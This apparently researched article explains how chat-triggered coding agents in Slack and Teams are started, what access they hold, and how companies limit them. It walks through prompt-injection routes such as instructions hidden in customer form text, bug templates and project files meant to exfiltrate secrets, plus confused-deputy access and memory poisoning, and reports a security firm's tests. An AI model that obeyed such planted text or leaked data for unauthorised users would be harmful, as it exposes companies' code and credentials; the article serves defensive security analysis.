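# Coding agents started from team chat: risks, access limits and company rules

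## How a chat message starts a coding agent, and what access the agent needs

A chat-triggered coding agent is an AI system that takes a programming task from a message in a chat tool, usually Slack or Microsoft Teams, and carries it out without step-by-step supervision. Someone mentions the agent with an @ and describes the task. The agent reads the conversation, copies the company's code to a remote computer, edits and tests it there, and posts a link to a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the main code. The person whose message starts or steers the agent is the requester. Much of the risk arises because, in many set-ups, the agent has rights to code and data that the requester lacks.

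Coding agents in team chat are recent. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released an early one. Its release note, *Background Agents in Slack*, describes an agent that reads the entire thread and opens pull requests, and a copy at Cursor Fan (2025) is dated 12 June 2025. In September 2025 GitHub, the code host that Microsoft owns, opened a public preview of its Copilot agent in Teams (*Work with Copilot coding agent in Microsoft Teams*). OpenAI added a Slack integration for its agent Codex on 6 October (*Codex is now generally available*, 2025), and by 28 October GitHub had extended Copilot to Slack (*Work with Copilot coding agent in Slack*).

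Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a research preview, introduced in *Claude Code and Slack*. In VentureBeat's example, a product manager reports a bug, tags Claude and gets back a pull request. Each session ran under the requester's own Claude account. Anthropic launched Claude Tag on 23 June 2026 with *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026). It gives the agent its own accounts, which everyone in a channel shares. The older bot stopped answering on 5 October 2026 in workspaces that belong to a Claude organisation, but Anthropic still offers it to individual subscribers in other workspaces.

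On 20 August 2026 Slack announced Slack Code, a type of channel for a single agent task, where the agent posts its code changes and previews for people to inspect. TechRepublic's *Slack Code* listed Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Vercel's agent and Cognition's Devin as the first integrations and said ChatGPT would follow; Slack now includes ChatGPT among the agents users can mention. A day after the announcement, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of a broader Copilot for Slack, and GitHub (2026) introduced shared Copilot sessions in Teams.

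Anyone who wants to know how much harm such an agent could do has five questions to ask about it:

1. Who may start the agent?
2. What text does it read?
3. Whose rights does it use?
4. Where can it send data?
5. What must a human approve?

The vendors' documentation answers most of them, with the reservation that it describes how the products ought to behave.

### The mention and the conversation

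Suppose a company has a channel for faults in its payment system. A monitoring program posts an alert that the refund page is failing, and the alert includes text a customer typed into the form. A product manager replies with a complaint copied from another customer's email. A contractor who tests the site but has no access to the repository (where the code and its history are stored) adds the steps to reproduce the fault. Then an engineer mentions the agent and asks for a fix.

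The agent's app must first detect its own name in a message, which requires a separate permission in Slack. Cursor's *Slack* lists eighteen permissions and the purpose of each. Another of these lets the app look up Slack users and match them with Cursor accounts, because Slack records who sent a message but not what that person may do with the code. Devin matches people by email address, and Cognition's *Slack* instructs every user to link an account before starting. In Teams, Cognition also checks the user's role before Devin creates a session.

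Vendors have different rules about who can start work. Under GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Slack*, only someone with write access to every repository in the session can have Copilot make changes, so an engineer with that access can start the work but a contractor without it cannot. By default, Claude Tag takes requests from anyone in the channel, including product managers and contractors. However, Anthropic keeps Claude off in channels with Slack guests unless an administrator enables it there, and GitHub does not let guests start or steer Copilot.

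The alert might even start the agent before any of the three people has read it. Cognition's *Devin's Slack Etiquette* describes channels that Devin watches, where a message about login errors in a billing service is enough to start an investigation. In the first version, a dozen messages about one unreliable deployment started a dozen separate sessions, so Cognition had to put a triage agent in front to recognise duplicates. Claude Tag can respond to a post from another program if the post contains "@Claude", even where administrators have restricted which people may use it. It also runs routines, which are jobs that start on a schedule or in response to an event, without a new request each time.

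Once started, the agent needs access to the conversation. Slack grants access to message history separately for public channels, private channels and direct messages, and a further permission lets the app download files such as logs and screenshots. Without these permissions, the agent would receive a request such as "please fix this" without the messages or files that explain it. Copilot captures the whole thread, and GitHub warns that the issues and pull requests it produces will store that context. Codex receives the message and the thread history, according to OpenAI's *Use Codex in Slack*. Anthropic explains that Claude Tag takes a window of the thread when someone mentions it partway through, leaving out other bots' replies, and that it can also read the channel's history and, by default, search public channels it has never joined.

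The engineer made the request but wrote only a small part of what the agent reads. The agent also reads the contractor's steps, the product manager's message and the two customers' texts, one of which came through the alert. Copilot's write-access check does not change this, because GitHub lets any participant provide input and uses all the messages in the conversation. Claude Tag's filter would drop the alert if it were among the replies, but the agent would still read the customer's words if the product manager quoted them.

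This matters because of prompt injection, in which someone writes text so that an agent reading it treats it as an instruction. The customer's form entry might contain a line telling any software that processes it to look up the payment system's passwords. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that this works because the system joins the user's request, the quoted email and everything else into one sequence, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a stranger's input as a command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user tricks a model into saying something it should refuse. Anthropic warned users of the earlier Claude Code in Slack that Claude might follow directions in other people's messages, and advised them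 to mention it only in conversations they trusted.

### Repository, sandbox and credentials

The agent next has to work out which code the thread concerns. Cursor first checks the request for repository names and keywords, then the requester's recent activity, the team's keyword rules, the channel's default and finally a general default. Codex picks from the environments the requester can access and falls back on the most recent one. The earlier Claude Code in Slack chose based on the conversation, so every participant had some influence over where the work would happen. Channel settings can also give people this influence. Any member of a Cursor team can change a channel's default repository, though Cursor posts a notice of who did it.

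At this step, the agent needs read access to code. If deceived, it could leak only what it can read from the company's repositories. A Copilot session can span eleven repositories. Administrators must specify which enterprise-owned repositories the Slack app can reach.

The agent copies the repository into a sandbox, an isolated and usually temporary computer where it runs code. It needs permission to run commands there so that it can test its changes, and most projects also have to download libraries before they will build. Claude Tag creates one sandbox per thread, releases it a few minutes after the agent finishes its turn, and builds a new one when someone replies. OpenAI's guide for companies building their own Slack agent also uses one Codex executor per thread. The isolation protects the company's live systems from bad commands and keeps each thread's files separate. Restricting what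 leaves the sandbox also requires egress control, a limit on the outside hosts that the sandbox can contact. In Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, the rule is to block every host that an administrator has not allowed.

Copying private code, looking up the error and pushing a fix all require credentials, which may belong to the requester or to the agent. Copilot uses the requester's GitHub permissions in a direct message, but creates pull requests under the app's name in a channel. In channels, Anthropic's Claude Tag acts in connected systems through a service identity, an account that belongs to the agent rather than to a person. Administrators grant this identity permissions by scope, which can be a channel, a workspace or the organisation. Each channel inherits its workspace's settings and adds its own.

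Anthropic argues for separate accounts because it isn't obvious whose permissions to use when, for example, three engineers and a product manager steer one session, and because a scheduled job may run long after its author has logged off. This also keeps personal accounts out of shared channels, so nobody can use the agent to reach a colleague's private documents.

It does, however, recreate an old computer security problem called the confused deputy, in which a person gets a program to do something that the program has the right to do but the person does not. The contractor in the example cannot open the repository, but if the channel has access, she can ask Claude Tag what is in it and the agent can read it for her. Anthropic acknowledges this, without using the term, and calls the access model unusual but necessary. Its remedy is for administrators to limit each channel's access to what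 the least-privileged member has, which works only as long as somebody keeps track of who has joined.

Claude Tag stores credentials outside the sandbox and adds them to requests at the network boundary, which makes it harder for malicious code to copy a key. However, an agent that has accepted a false instruction can still make requests that use the key.

Other connections often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. For example, an MCP server for the company's error tracker would let the agent fetch the full record behind the alert. For Copilot, a repository administrator chooses the repository's MCP servers, the tools the agent may call on them, and their credentials. Each new connection makes the agent more useful for debugging but may also expose it to more private data and more text from people outside the company.

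### The pull request and the reply

The agent needs write access to the repository to submit its fix. It pushes a branch (a separate line of changes) and opens a pull request. Claude Tag usually opens a draft under the name of the Claude GitHub App, while its predecessor gave the requester a button to press first. The decision to merge is the most familiar approval step, meaning a point where the agent's action waits for a human or an automatic check in place of one. GitHub makes this step stricter by default for pull requests that Copilot opens from a channel. But the reviewer is checking code after the agent has already read the thread, run its commands and made its network requests. If one of those requests sent a password outside the company, rejecting the pull request will not undo the leak.

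Finally, the app replies in the thread, which requires permission to post messages and, for images or logs, to upload files. Codex's replies may include information from the environment in which it worked, so OpenAI lets Enterprise administrators reduce them to just a link. If a reply in the payments channel quotes ten lines of source code, the contractor can read those lines even though she cannot open the repository. Cursor can also read from and post to other Slack channels during a task, and Claude Tag can post in other public channels it belongs to, with a line that names the conversation the message came from.

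After the reply, the session waits for further messages. With Claude Tag, anyone in the channel can redirect the work by sending another message, without mentioning the agent again. Cursor has a team setting that controls who can follow up, and GitHub lets only people with write access steer the agent.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, anyone who can add text to what it reads could steal private data by including instructions to find the data and send it out.

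All three are present in the refund thread. The repository is private, and the form entry comes from a stranger. Willison counts anything that can make a web request, load an image or show a clickable link as a way for data to get out. A sandbox that can download libraries from any address can usually upload to any address too. In the form, the customer could tell the agent to add the contents of a settings file to the end of a particular web address and then open that address, perhaps claiming that this reproduces the bug. This could leak the file without any employee doing anything wrong.

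Removing one element is enough to stop this kind of theft. The outward channel is the easiest to restrict, because a programming agent can hardly do without private code and a bug report is nearly always text that someone else wrote. Vendors closed that channel in most of the cases Willison collected. It is difficult to close completely for a chat-triggered agent, which must write to GitHub and Slack to do its job. One of Willison's examples is GitHub's own MCP server, which could read public issues that an attacker had filed, access private repositories, and publish their contents in a pull request.

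As evidence, Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks. His collection, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, was still growing in 2026. The list shows that the weakness is common to many vendors, but not how often attacks succeed against a current model with current defences. Willison doubts that filters will solve the problem, because if a product stops 95% of attacks, an attacker can keep rephrasing until one gets through.

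The trifecta covers only data theft, which is one part of the danger. Suppose the hidden instruction asks the agent to weaken a password check on the refund page. The agent can do this without any way to send data out, and the reviewer of the pull request is the person in a position to catch it.

### Compared with an agent on a developer's own machine

A programmer can run much the same kind of agent on a laptop. One person starts it there, it uses that person's access rights, and that person is often sitting in front of it. Prompt injection is a danger there too, because the agent still reads web pages, issue reports and other people's code. In a chat channel, more people can start the agent, and it reads text from many more people, including customers and colleagues who did not know that an agent with access to the code would read what they wrote.

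An agent started from chat may also run with nobody watching. Anthropic promotes Claude Tag for projects that run over hours or days. During a long task, the agent reports progress by editing a checklist in its first reply. Slack doesn't notify people when a message is edited, so they see the progress only if they open the thread. A developer running an agent on a laptop is more likely to notice odd commands. That advantage has shrunk because Anthropic made auto mode, which spares users many permission prompts, the default in Claude Code for several plans, as Willison noted in 2026. A laptop also carries its own risk, because it may hold saved passwords and personal files that a fresh sandbox does not contain.

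Starting an agent in chat makes it more likely that a colleague will see the work and step in. Salesforce, which owns Slack, argues for Slack Code in *Agentic coding is now multiplayer* by saying that when one person works with an agent elsewhere, nobody else can see the work. The argument is sound, though Salesforce is using it to sell a product. In the payments thread, the contractor can point out that the agent has fixed the wrong page, and the product manager can see that work has begun. In an example published by Cognition, one colleague asks for a check on mobile screens and another requests a small change after reviewing the code, all within twenty minutes of the first report. Claude Tag also keeps a log for administrators of what the agent did and who requested each task.

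Colleagues can stop the agent too. Claude Tag puts a Stop button under a running channel thread and then posts the name of whoever pressed it, and a Slack Code channel shows a status marker from which people can halt Devin. In an ordinary thread, typing "stop" mutes Devin, which then receives no more of the thread's messages until someone mentions it again. Typing "EXIT" ends the session. Guests cannot stop Claude. Claude Tag keeps any reply it has already read, even if someone deletes it, so a colleague who spots a misleading reply has to post a correction. Anything the agent has already pushed to GitHub or posted in Slack stays there after the session closes.

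## Claude Tag: one set of permissions for everyone in a channel

Claude Tag gives everyone in a Slack channel the same access to the company's systems, regardless of each person's own permissions. It is in public beta for organisations on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans and works only in Slack.

Pluto Security, which sells security products for workplace AI, tested Claude Tag in a live workspace in July 2026. Anthropic has since changed several defaults, so some of Pluto's results are out of date.

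### From the mention to the connected system

A new installation can read and post in Slack but has no access of its own to other systems. An owner, the highest administrator of the company's Claude organisation, must give the agent an account in each one. For a data warehouse or an issue tracker, this means creating a service account and saving its key. The owner then groups keys, repositories, allowed internet domains, plugins and instructions into what Anthropic calls a bundle, for one kind of work such as support triage. A bundle takes effect only when the owner applies it to a scope.

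Suppose an engineer asks Claude to count failed refunds before and after the latest release. The work then runs as follows:

1. Claude opens a session tied to the Slack thread and starts a sandbox.
2. Code in the sandbox sends a query to the data warehouse, without a key.
3. The query reaches Agent Proxy, the network boundary between the sandbox and everything outside it, which checks the address against the administrator's rules.
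4. The proxy takes the warehouse key from a separate store, attaches it and forwards the query.
5. The warehouse answers as it would answer any request from that service account, and Claude posts the result in the thread.

The key stays out of the sandbox even for Amazon's cloud services, which require a program to sign every request with its key. According to Pluto, the sandbox signs each request with placeholder values, and the proxy signs it again with the real key.

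The proxy lets a request through if any one of three settings allows the destination. If a connector's rule covers it, the proxy adds the key. If an administrator has listed the domain in a bundle, or the network setting of the sandbox's environment permits it, the request goes out without a key. The proxy blocks everything else, and Claude names the blocked host in the thread so that an administrator can add it. Since one match is enough, a broad environment setting can allow domains that an administrator left off the list. The one exception is that if a domain entry permits only certain kinds of request to a host, such as reading, the environment setting cannot add others.

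A new environment can reach a documented set of package registries and developer sites before anyone configures it, so network access is not entirely "blocked by default". Administrators can choose stricter settings, including no network access.

Requests to GitHub and web searches do not follow these rules. GitHub requests pass through a separate proxy. Web searches run on Anthropic's servers, and administrators cannot turn them off. Anthropic argues that a search gives data no new way out of the sandbox, because the search terms reach its servers by the same route as everything else the model processes. When Claude opens a page it found by searching, the sandbox fetches the page, so the proxy's rules apply.

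### How permissions add up

A channel has its own bundles as well as those it inherits. If more than one holds credentials for the same host, Claude uses the credentials from the narrowest scope. The channel gets the repository grants and plugins from all of its bundles.

In this example, a company gives every channel access to its staff handbook repository and a key to the issue tracker. It adds the website's repository and a read-only data warehouse key for its main workspace. One private channel, #payments-core, also gets the payments repository and a warehouse key with write access. The public channel #site-bugs gets no additional access.

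| | #site-bugs (public) | #payments-core (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | Handbook, website | Handbook, website, payments |
| Issue tracker | Organisation's key | Organisation's key |
| Data warehouse | Workspace's read-only key | Channel's key, which can write |

In #payments-core, the writing key replaces the read-only one. If the warehouse rejects the writing key, perhaps because it has expired, Claude does not fall back on the read-only key, even for a query that only reads. An administrator can use the same rule to reduce access in a channel by attaching a weaker key there. Access to repositories can't be reduced this way. If the workspace grants access to the website's code, #payments-core has it too, so a company that wants to keep a repository out of one channel should not grant access to it at a wider scope.

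If an administrator attaches the payments bundle to #site-bugs to speed up repairs, a contractor could join the channel and ask Claude to read the payments code, since most Slack workspaces let any member join a public channel. Anthropic warns that anyone who can join the channel can then use Claude to reach everything in the bundle, and recommends keeping powerful credentials in private channels.

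Owners can also attach a bundle to every channel whose name matches a pattern. With a rule for names that begin with "inc-", Claude joins each new public incident channel with the incident team's access. But anyone who can rename a channel can attach the bundle to it by making its name match the pattern. At many companies, few people would expect a channel's name to determine who can query a production system.

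Custom instructions also accumulate from the widest scope to the narrowest. By default, anyone in a channel who belongs to the company's Claude organisation can edit that channel's instructions. Anthropic describes them as guidance that does not reliably block actions, so telling Claude never to read the payments code would be less reliable than denying it access to the repository.

### Why the agent does not act as the user

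Most Slack integrations use the requester's own permissions. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) gives the example of Slack's GitHub app, which uses each person's GitHub authorisation and shows them only what they can already see. Claude Tag works the same way in most one-to-one direct messages, but not in channels.

Anthropic sets the agent's permissions by channel, rather than by user as older systems do, because it is hard to choose one person's permissions for a shared session and because agents now work alone for longer. Anthropic estimates that the length of task agents can reliably complete doubles roughly every four months. A separate identity also makes the agent's access easier to withdraw, since an administrator can revoke it once without searching for the agent's activity in dozens of employees' accounts.

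Anthropic concedes that this design creates the confused-deputy problem. Its reasons explain why a shared agent needs its own accounts, especially for scheduled work, but not why the system should ignore the requester's rights when there is a requester. Claude Tag could require both the channel and the person to have permission, much as GitHub checks for write access before Copilot changes code. This would be harder for Anthropic because it would have to know which account in each service belongs to which Slack user. Claude Tag connects to many services and by default accepts requests from people who have no Claude account.

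In its June post introducing the access model, Anthropic promised an "identity-aware overlay" that would let Claude act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allowed it. It also promised one-time credential grants, which would let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access.

Neither feature appears in Anthropic's current documentation of identity, scopes and access settings, which still states that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked". The nearest addition is personal connectors, which let Claude use a requester's own calendar, email or other tools for a task in a channel. At first only a limited number of organisations had them, according to Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels*. Claude sends the requester a private prompt, and the requester can allow the work, allow it but review each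 result before it appears in the channel, or refuse. Claude does the work under the requester's name and cannot use those tools for other people's requests in the thread.

Personal connectors solve a different problem from the overlay. For one task, they give Claude the requester's access as well as the channel's, whereas the overlay would limit Claude to what both the channel and the requester can access.

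Until the overlay exists, whoever manages a channel's membership also decides who can direct the agent's access. Tenable, a security company that has a partnership with Anthropic, concludes that Slack configuration has become part of access control and that companies should review bundles and membership together. It correctly notes that an invitation gives the new member no permissions of their own, but this makes little difference to someone who can ask Claude to read the file they want to see. Tenable recommends an approval step for invitations to sensitive channels, and per-user access wherever a shared agent isn't necessary.

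Tenable reported its concerns to Anthropic on 30 June. Anthropic replied within three hours and explained the access model. Two days later, it said its product team would consider the feedback about setup and documentation. Tenable then published its findings as advice on configuration.

According to the same article, Tenable found that for services such as Google Drive, a bundle reuses the authorisation of the administrator who connected the service. An administrator who connects Drive while signed in to a personal work account could therefore expose their own files to the channel, despite Anthropic's assurance that channels involve no personal credentials. Creating a dedicated account for Claude avoids this, and Pluto reports that Anthropic recommends it.

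Anthropic's advice on how much access to grant is mixed. It found from its own use of Claude Tag that each additional system makes the others more useful, and it says the most successful teams grant generous access from the start and reduce it later. But it also advises companies to begin with a few channels, read the audit trail and extend access one grant at a time. The gradual approach is better for channels with mixed membership, because removing access to a repository later does not delete what Claude has already quoted from it in a thread.

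### Defaults and controls

The current defaults, as Anthropic documents them, leave Claude open to colleagues and closed to outsiders.

| Setting | Default | What administrators can change |
|---|---|---|
| Who can tag Claude | Anyone in the connected Slack workspace | Members of the Claude organisation (Team plan) or selected roles (Enterprise plan) |
| Channels with Slack guests | Claude does not answer | Allow limited or full access |
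| Channels shared with another company | Claude does not answer | Allow limited access |
| Replies without a mention | On, when Claude judges a reply useful | Turn off for a channel |
| Slack search | All public channels | Only channels Claude has joined |
| Direct messages | On | Turn off for the whole organisation |

Restricting Claude by role takes more work than the table suggests, because every built-in role on the Enterprise plan includes permission to use it. To exclude certain employees, an owner must create a custom role without that permission and assign them to it. A person who belongs to several groups has access if any one of their roles grants it.

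Excluding someone from using Claude also has less effect than it used to. In July, according to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*, Claude could see that an excluded member had replied in a thread but could not read the reply. Now it reads the reply as background, with a label showing that the writer cannot use Claude. This gives Claude more of the discussion to work with, but role restriction no longer keeps an excluded person's text, or anything they paste, away from the agent.

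For channels with guests, administrators can choose a setting called "Channel only". While a guest is present, Claude can use only the repositories, connectors and instructions that an administrator attached directly to the channel, not those inherited from the workspace or the organisation. Guests can ask Claude for work but cannot approve permission requests. A contractor who joins Slack as a guest therefore reduces what Claude can reach for everybody in the channel. A company that gives contractors full memberships for convenience loses this protection, because they then get the same access as the engineers.

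In July, Claude Tag could not be used in channels shared with another company, and no setting could change that. Administrators can now allow it in those channels with the same limited access. Once they do, any bundle attached directly to such a channel also serves the other company's employees, even if an administrator attached it before the channel was shared. Anthropic tells administrators to check a channel's bundles and saved notes before sharing it.

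Pluto's finding that nobody could reach the company's service credentials through direct messages no longer holds. When Pluto's testers messaged Claude privately, it refused to work until they connected their own accounts. Anthropic has since started letting workspace members without a Claude account use direct messages for up to seven days at the company's expense. These sessions run under the agent's own identity and, according to Anthropic, have access to the same bundles as a channel the member might create. By default, such a member can therefore use workspace-wide credentials in a conversation that no colleague sees. Companies can prevent this by restricting who can use Claude.

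Companies can cap spending for the organisation and for individual channels, and Claude declines work that would exceed a cap. On the Enterprise plan, an owner can name channel managers, who add repositories and credentials for their own channels. A channel manager can add only repositories that their GitHub account administers, but Claude Tag does not check the personal access rights of someone who asks it to read the code.

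Anthropic publishes a list of controls that Claude Tag lacks. Companies cannot cap what one person spends in channels, restrict a single channel to a list of approved users, or switch off web search. They can narrow Slack search but not disable it. Anthropic does not apply a company's list of approved network addresses to messages sent through Slack, because those arrive from Slack's servers. Anthropic has removed two items from the list since July, as administrators can now block channels by name before anyone invites Claude and confine its search to channels it has joined. Because companies cannot set a user list for a single channel, channel membership is the only way to let a few people use Claude in one channel and not in others, which supports Tenable's argument.

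### Tests of the network and of prompt injection

Pluto ran its tests in a workspace it controlled, using harmless marker facts, its own repositories and its own web servers. It compared the results with Anthropic's documentation and audit records. Claude Tag ran on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time.

To test the network boundary, the testers asked Claude to contact a server that no rule allowed. The proxy refused the connection, and Anthropic's log recorded one denied request with the user, channel and thread. They then asked Claude to read and summarise an ordinary page on their own server, in case its page-reading tool took a different route. The proxy blocked that as well, and a unique code on the page never appeared in the answer. Slack also fetches links to build previews, so the testers had to separate its requests from Claude's.

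This is the most reassuring of Pluto's results, because the proxy enforces the limit even when the model has been deceived. But the proxy blocks only destinations that the company has not allowed, so a deceived agent could still write private data into a GitHub issue.

The testers next hid instructions in Slack messages, GitHub issues and repository documents, then asked Claude for something neutral, such as a summary. Some instructions were blunt, while others imitated a colleague's request or a team convention. Claude refused all of them and flagged most of them. The testers also wrote a channel instruction telling Claude to treat commands inside pasted tickets as already authorised. Claude followed the harmless part and rejected the rest.

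Two of the tests were subtler. In one, the repository's troubleshooting guide and bug-report template included requests for the sandbox's environment variables and network details, which can contain secrets. No sentence looked like an attack. Claude ran the failing tests and filed the bug report, but left those details out and flagged the template as an attempt to extract data. In the other test, the requests were in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude loads automatically when it copies a repository. Claude put a tag at the start of its summaries as requested, but declined to post to another channel or add a tracking code.

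Part of this resistance comes from how Anthropic labels text. When Claude fetches channel history, it also receives a notice to treat the messages as data, not instructions. The rest depends on the model's judgement, which can vary between runs. Pluto acknowledges that it tested only a small set of attacks and advises companies to assume that a better attack will eventually succeed. Pluto has a commercial interest in that advice, but it also reported results that favour Anthropic, and the advice follows from the small size of the test. Administrators can also choose a different model for each scope, and Pluto's results for Opus 4.8 may not apply to other models.

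Pluto also tried to use Claude to read a private channel from outside. Claude gave a non-member nothing and refused a member who asked from another channel, even after the member supplied the private channel's internal identifier. Claude read the channel only when asked inside it, so the confused-deputy problem does not extend to private Slack conversations. Pluto also reported that Claude ignores messages posted by programs, but Anthropic's documentation contradicts this.

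### Memory and routines

Claude Tag keeps notes about each channel's decisions and conventions, both when users ask and on its own initiative. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, in July it automatically shared notes from public channels across the workspace. Pluto saved a marker fact in one public channel, and a different user who had never joined that channel then retrieved it word for word from another public channel. When later asked an open-ended question, Claude brought up the fact again and mentioned that others had recently asked about it. A fact saved in a private channel did not appear in a public one.

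Secrecy was a minor concern, because most members could have joined the public channel and read the message there. False information is the greater danger. Someone could save a plausible but wrong deployment procedure in an obscure channel, and Claude might repeat it elsewhere as established practice. Claude refused to save a value that Pluto described as an access code, but accepted the same value when the testers called it something harmless.

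Anthropic has since given every public channel its own notes, with separate workspace notes for conventions that apply everywhere. Claude can add to the workspace notes from any public channel and reads them in every channel of the workspace, including private ones. Keeping separate notes for each channel should keep many local facts out of other channels, but a false workspace note can still influence work in a private channel whose members never saw the conversation it came from.

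In another change, a private channel now keeps its notes when it becomes public, which it did not do before. Anyone making a private channel public should review its notes first, because new members will be able to ask Claude for them.

A routine has the same access as the channel where someone creates it. A Pluto tester set up a daily job with one sentence, and Claude scheduled it without asking for approval. When the testers hid a request for a routine inside a ticket, Claude refused and asked for a direct instruction. Any member can change or stop a routine. According to Anthropic's *Set up routines*, a routine continues if its creator leaves the organisation but stops if someone removes the creator from the channel.

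A routine can access only what its creator could already ask Claude to access, but it keeps reading new material when nobody is present. One of Anthropic's sample routines checks an alerting dashboard every two hours and investigates anything new, so an instruction hidden in a customer's form entry could reach the agent overnight.

Claude Tag has a permission checker that can flag or stop an action. Administrators can approve such actions in advance for a scope by writing plain sentences, which Anthropic calls "auto mode allow rules". A rule that saves an engineer from repeated interruptions also applies when a contractor or a routine triggers the action. However, Pluto found that Claude cannot write to GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated builds and releases, and that no setting lifts the block. Claude can propose changes to its own skills, but a human has to merge them.

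### What administrators can trace

To test the logs, Pluto had Claude create a GitHub issue, then downloaded Anthropic's record of network requests for that hour and the hours around it. The issue was not in the record. Anthropic stated next to the download button that "Git and MCP traffic aren't included", so the record omits code changes and many actions in connected tools. GitHub still showed the issue under the Claude app's name, so Pluto's claim that these actions leave no trace is true only of the export. Pluto itself advises companies to check the connected services' own logs.

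Anthropic now describes the export more cautiously, as a "best effort" record in which a missing entry does not prove that Claude made no request. It directs administrators to several other records. Commits and pull requests link to the Slack thread they came from. Other connected services record what Claude does under its service account. Enterprise customers who have enabled Anthropic's Compliance API can read session transcripts, including each tool call and its result.

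There is still no log that lists every task and who asked for it. If Claude reads a table of customer addresses in a data warehouse, the warehouse's log shows only the service account. To find the requester, an administrator has to match the time to a Slack thread or a transcript, and companies on the Team plan have no transcripts. Pluto found that the list of scheduled routines did not show who had created each one, but Anthropic now includes the creator's name in the routine's details.

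Some ways of shutting Claude down also delete evidence. According to Anthropic, removing a channel's scope erases its sessions, memory and routines on Anthropic's side, and uninstalling the app erases them for the whole workspace. A company that suspects misuse can instead switch Claude off in the channel, which stops it from responding there but keeps the records.

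## GitHub Copilot and Slack Code: checks on the requester and sign-off before merging

GitHub checks the person who asks, whereas Claude Tag's permissions depend on the channel. Copilot changes code only if the requester has write access to every repository in the session. GitHub also bars Slack guests and outside collaborators from starting or steering a session. Outside collaborators have access to some of an organisation's repositories without being members of it, so even one who can push code on GitHub cannot ask Copilot to do it from Slack.

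### What the write-access check stops

In the refund thread, the contractor could not get Copilot to change any code by mentioning it. The engineer could get a fix, but only in repositories he could edit himself. This removes most of the confused-deputy problem for code changes, because Copilot does not let anyone change a repository they could not already change. GitHub applies the same principle to issues, which Copilot creates only where the requester has permission to create them.

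The check on the requester gives much less protection against prompt injection. On its own site, GitHub hides comments by people without write access from the agent. In Slack and Teams, it passes on the whole thread, and its documentation mentions no exception for guests. Suppose the contractor from the refund example suggests that the page should skip a signature check. Copilot won't receive her suggestion if she writes it under an issue on GitHub, but if she writes it in the Slack thread and the engineer then types "@GitHub please fix this", Copilot will receive it together with a request from someone entitled to make one.

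GitHub also filters hidden characters, such as text in an HTML comment in an issue, to catch instructions a human reader would not see. The filter does not catch visible instructions, such as one halfway down a long error log that nobody reads to the end.

GitHub's descriptions differ on what people without write access may do. According to the Slack documentation, they can provide input but cannot steer. In the August launch note, GitHub wrote that anyone can join a Copilot channel, redirect the approach or stop the session. For Teams, GitHub announced that anyone in the conversation can help steer, but only people with write access can trigger changes. The difference matters less than it seems to because, according to GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Teams*, Copilot takes in all the messages since the previous mention each time someone mentions it again. A product manager's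 objection or a contractor's advice therefore goes into the next round of work, even if the engineer who triggers it has only written "try again".

GitHub's rule ensures that someone with write access asks for the work, but not that this person has read the thread first. GitHub suggests sending Copilot a direct message instead to limit what it reads.

### Two identities and one more approval

Copilot's use of the app's identity in channels, in place of the requester's own account as in direct messages, complicates a common safeguard.

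Many companies require at least one approval before anyone can merge a pull request, so that a second person looks at every change. People cannot approve pull requests they opened themselves. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if someone asks Copilot for a pull request, their approval does not count towards the required number either. But several people may have shaped a pull request that comes from a channel, and GitHub does not attribute it to any of them.

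GitHub's answer is to demand one more approval for these pull requests, provided that the repository already requires at least one:

| Approvals the repository normally requires | Approvals for a Copilot pull request from a channel |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |

When one approval is required, a colleague must approve the result even if the engineer who started the session also approves it. GitHub does not explain whether the engineer's approval counts in this case. If it doesn't, two colleagues have to approve, and a team with only two people who can review code could not merge the change without relaxing the rule. GitHub also does not exclude others who steered the session from approving, so two engineers who made the same mistaken assumption in the thread could both approve the resulting code.

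The weak point is the repository that requires no approvals, shown in the first row of the table. It has the least protection to begin with, and it still requires no approvals for Copilot's work. Copilot opens its pull request as a draft and cannot mark it as ready, approve it or merge it. A person has to mark it as ready and merge it, but the engineer who asked for the change can do both alone. If a company raises the requirement from zero to one, Copilot's work from channels needs two approvals.

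The additional approval is part of GitHub's rulesets, sets of conditions that administrators attach to important branches. Administrators can exempt particular roles, teams or apps, which can then merge without meeting the conditions. In its August announcements, GitHub described the extra approval as something administrators can require, but its documentation for both Slack and Teams describes it as on by default. A company that relies on it should check the setting in its own repositories.

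The extra approval might not come from a human either. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that Copilot's reviews can count towards the required number of approvals. This feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. GitHub has not stated how the two rules combine. If Copilot's approval can count as one of the two required, only one human approval is needed, and if the requester's own approval counts, one person could again merge a change without a colleague's approval. GitHub's *Application card*, which describes the limits of these features, advises customers to supplement Copilot's reviews with careful human review.

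### What a session can reach

Copilot in Slack cannot access an enterprise repository unless administrators have given the Slack app access to it, even if the engineer making the request edits that repository every day.

A session can include up to eleven repositories, which must all belong to the same organisation or personal account. Combining repositories is useful when a change affects both a service and the website that calls it, with a linked pull request in each. The requester needs write access to every repository, so adding more makes the check stricter, but it also gives the agent more data that it could leak. GitHub's documentation for Slack contains no rule against combining a private repository with a public one. In such a session, a deceived agent could copy private text into a public pull request, much as in Willison's example of GitHub's MCP server.

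Channel defaults are easier to overlook. If nobody has chosen a default repository, Copilot uses the one from the first session in the channel, and everyone else's requests then go there unless they name another. This doesn't give anyone new access, because GitHub still checks each requester, but it can send work to the wrong repository. For example, if a company keeps the old and new versions of its payment site in separate repositories, an engineer who asks for a fix to the refund page may get a pull request in whichever version a colleague used first.

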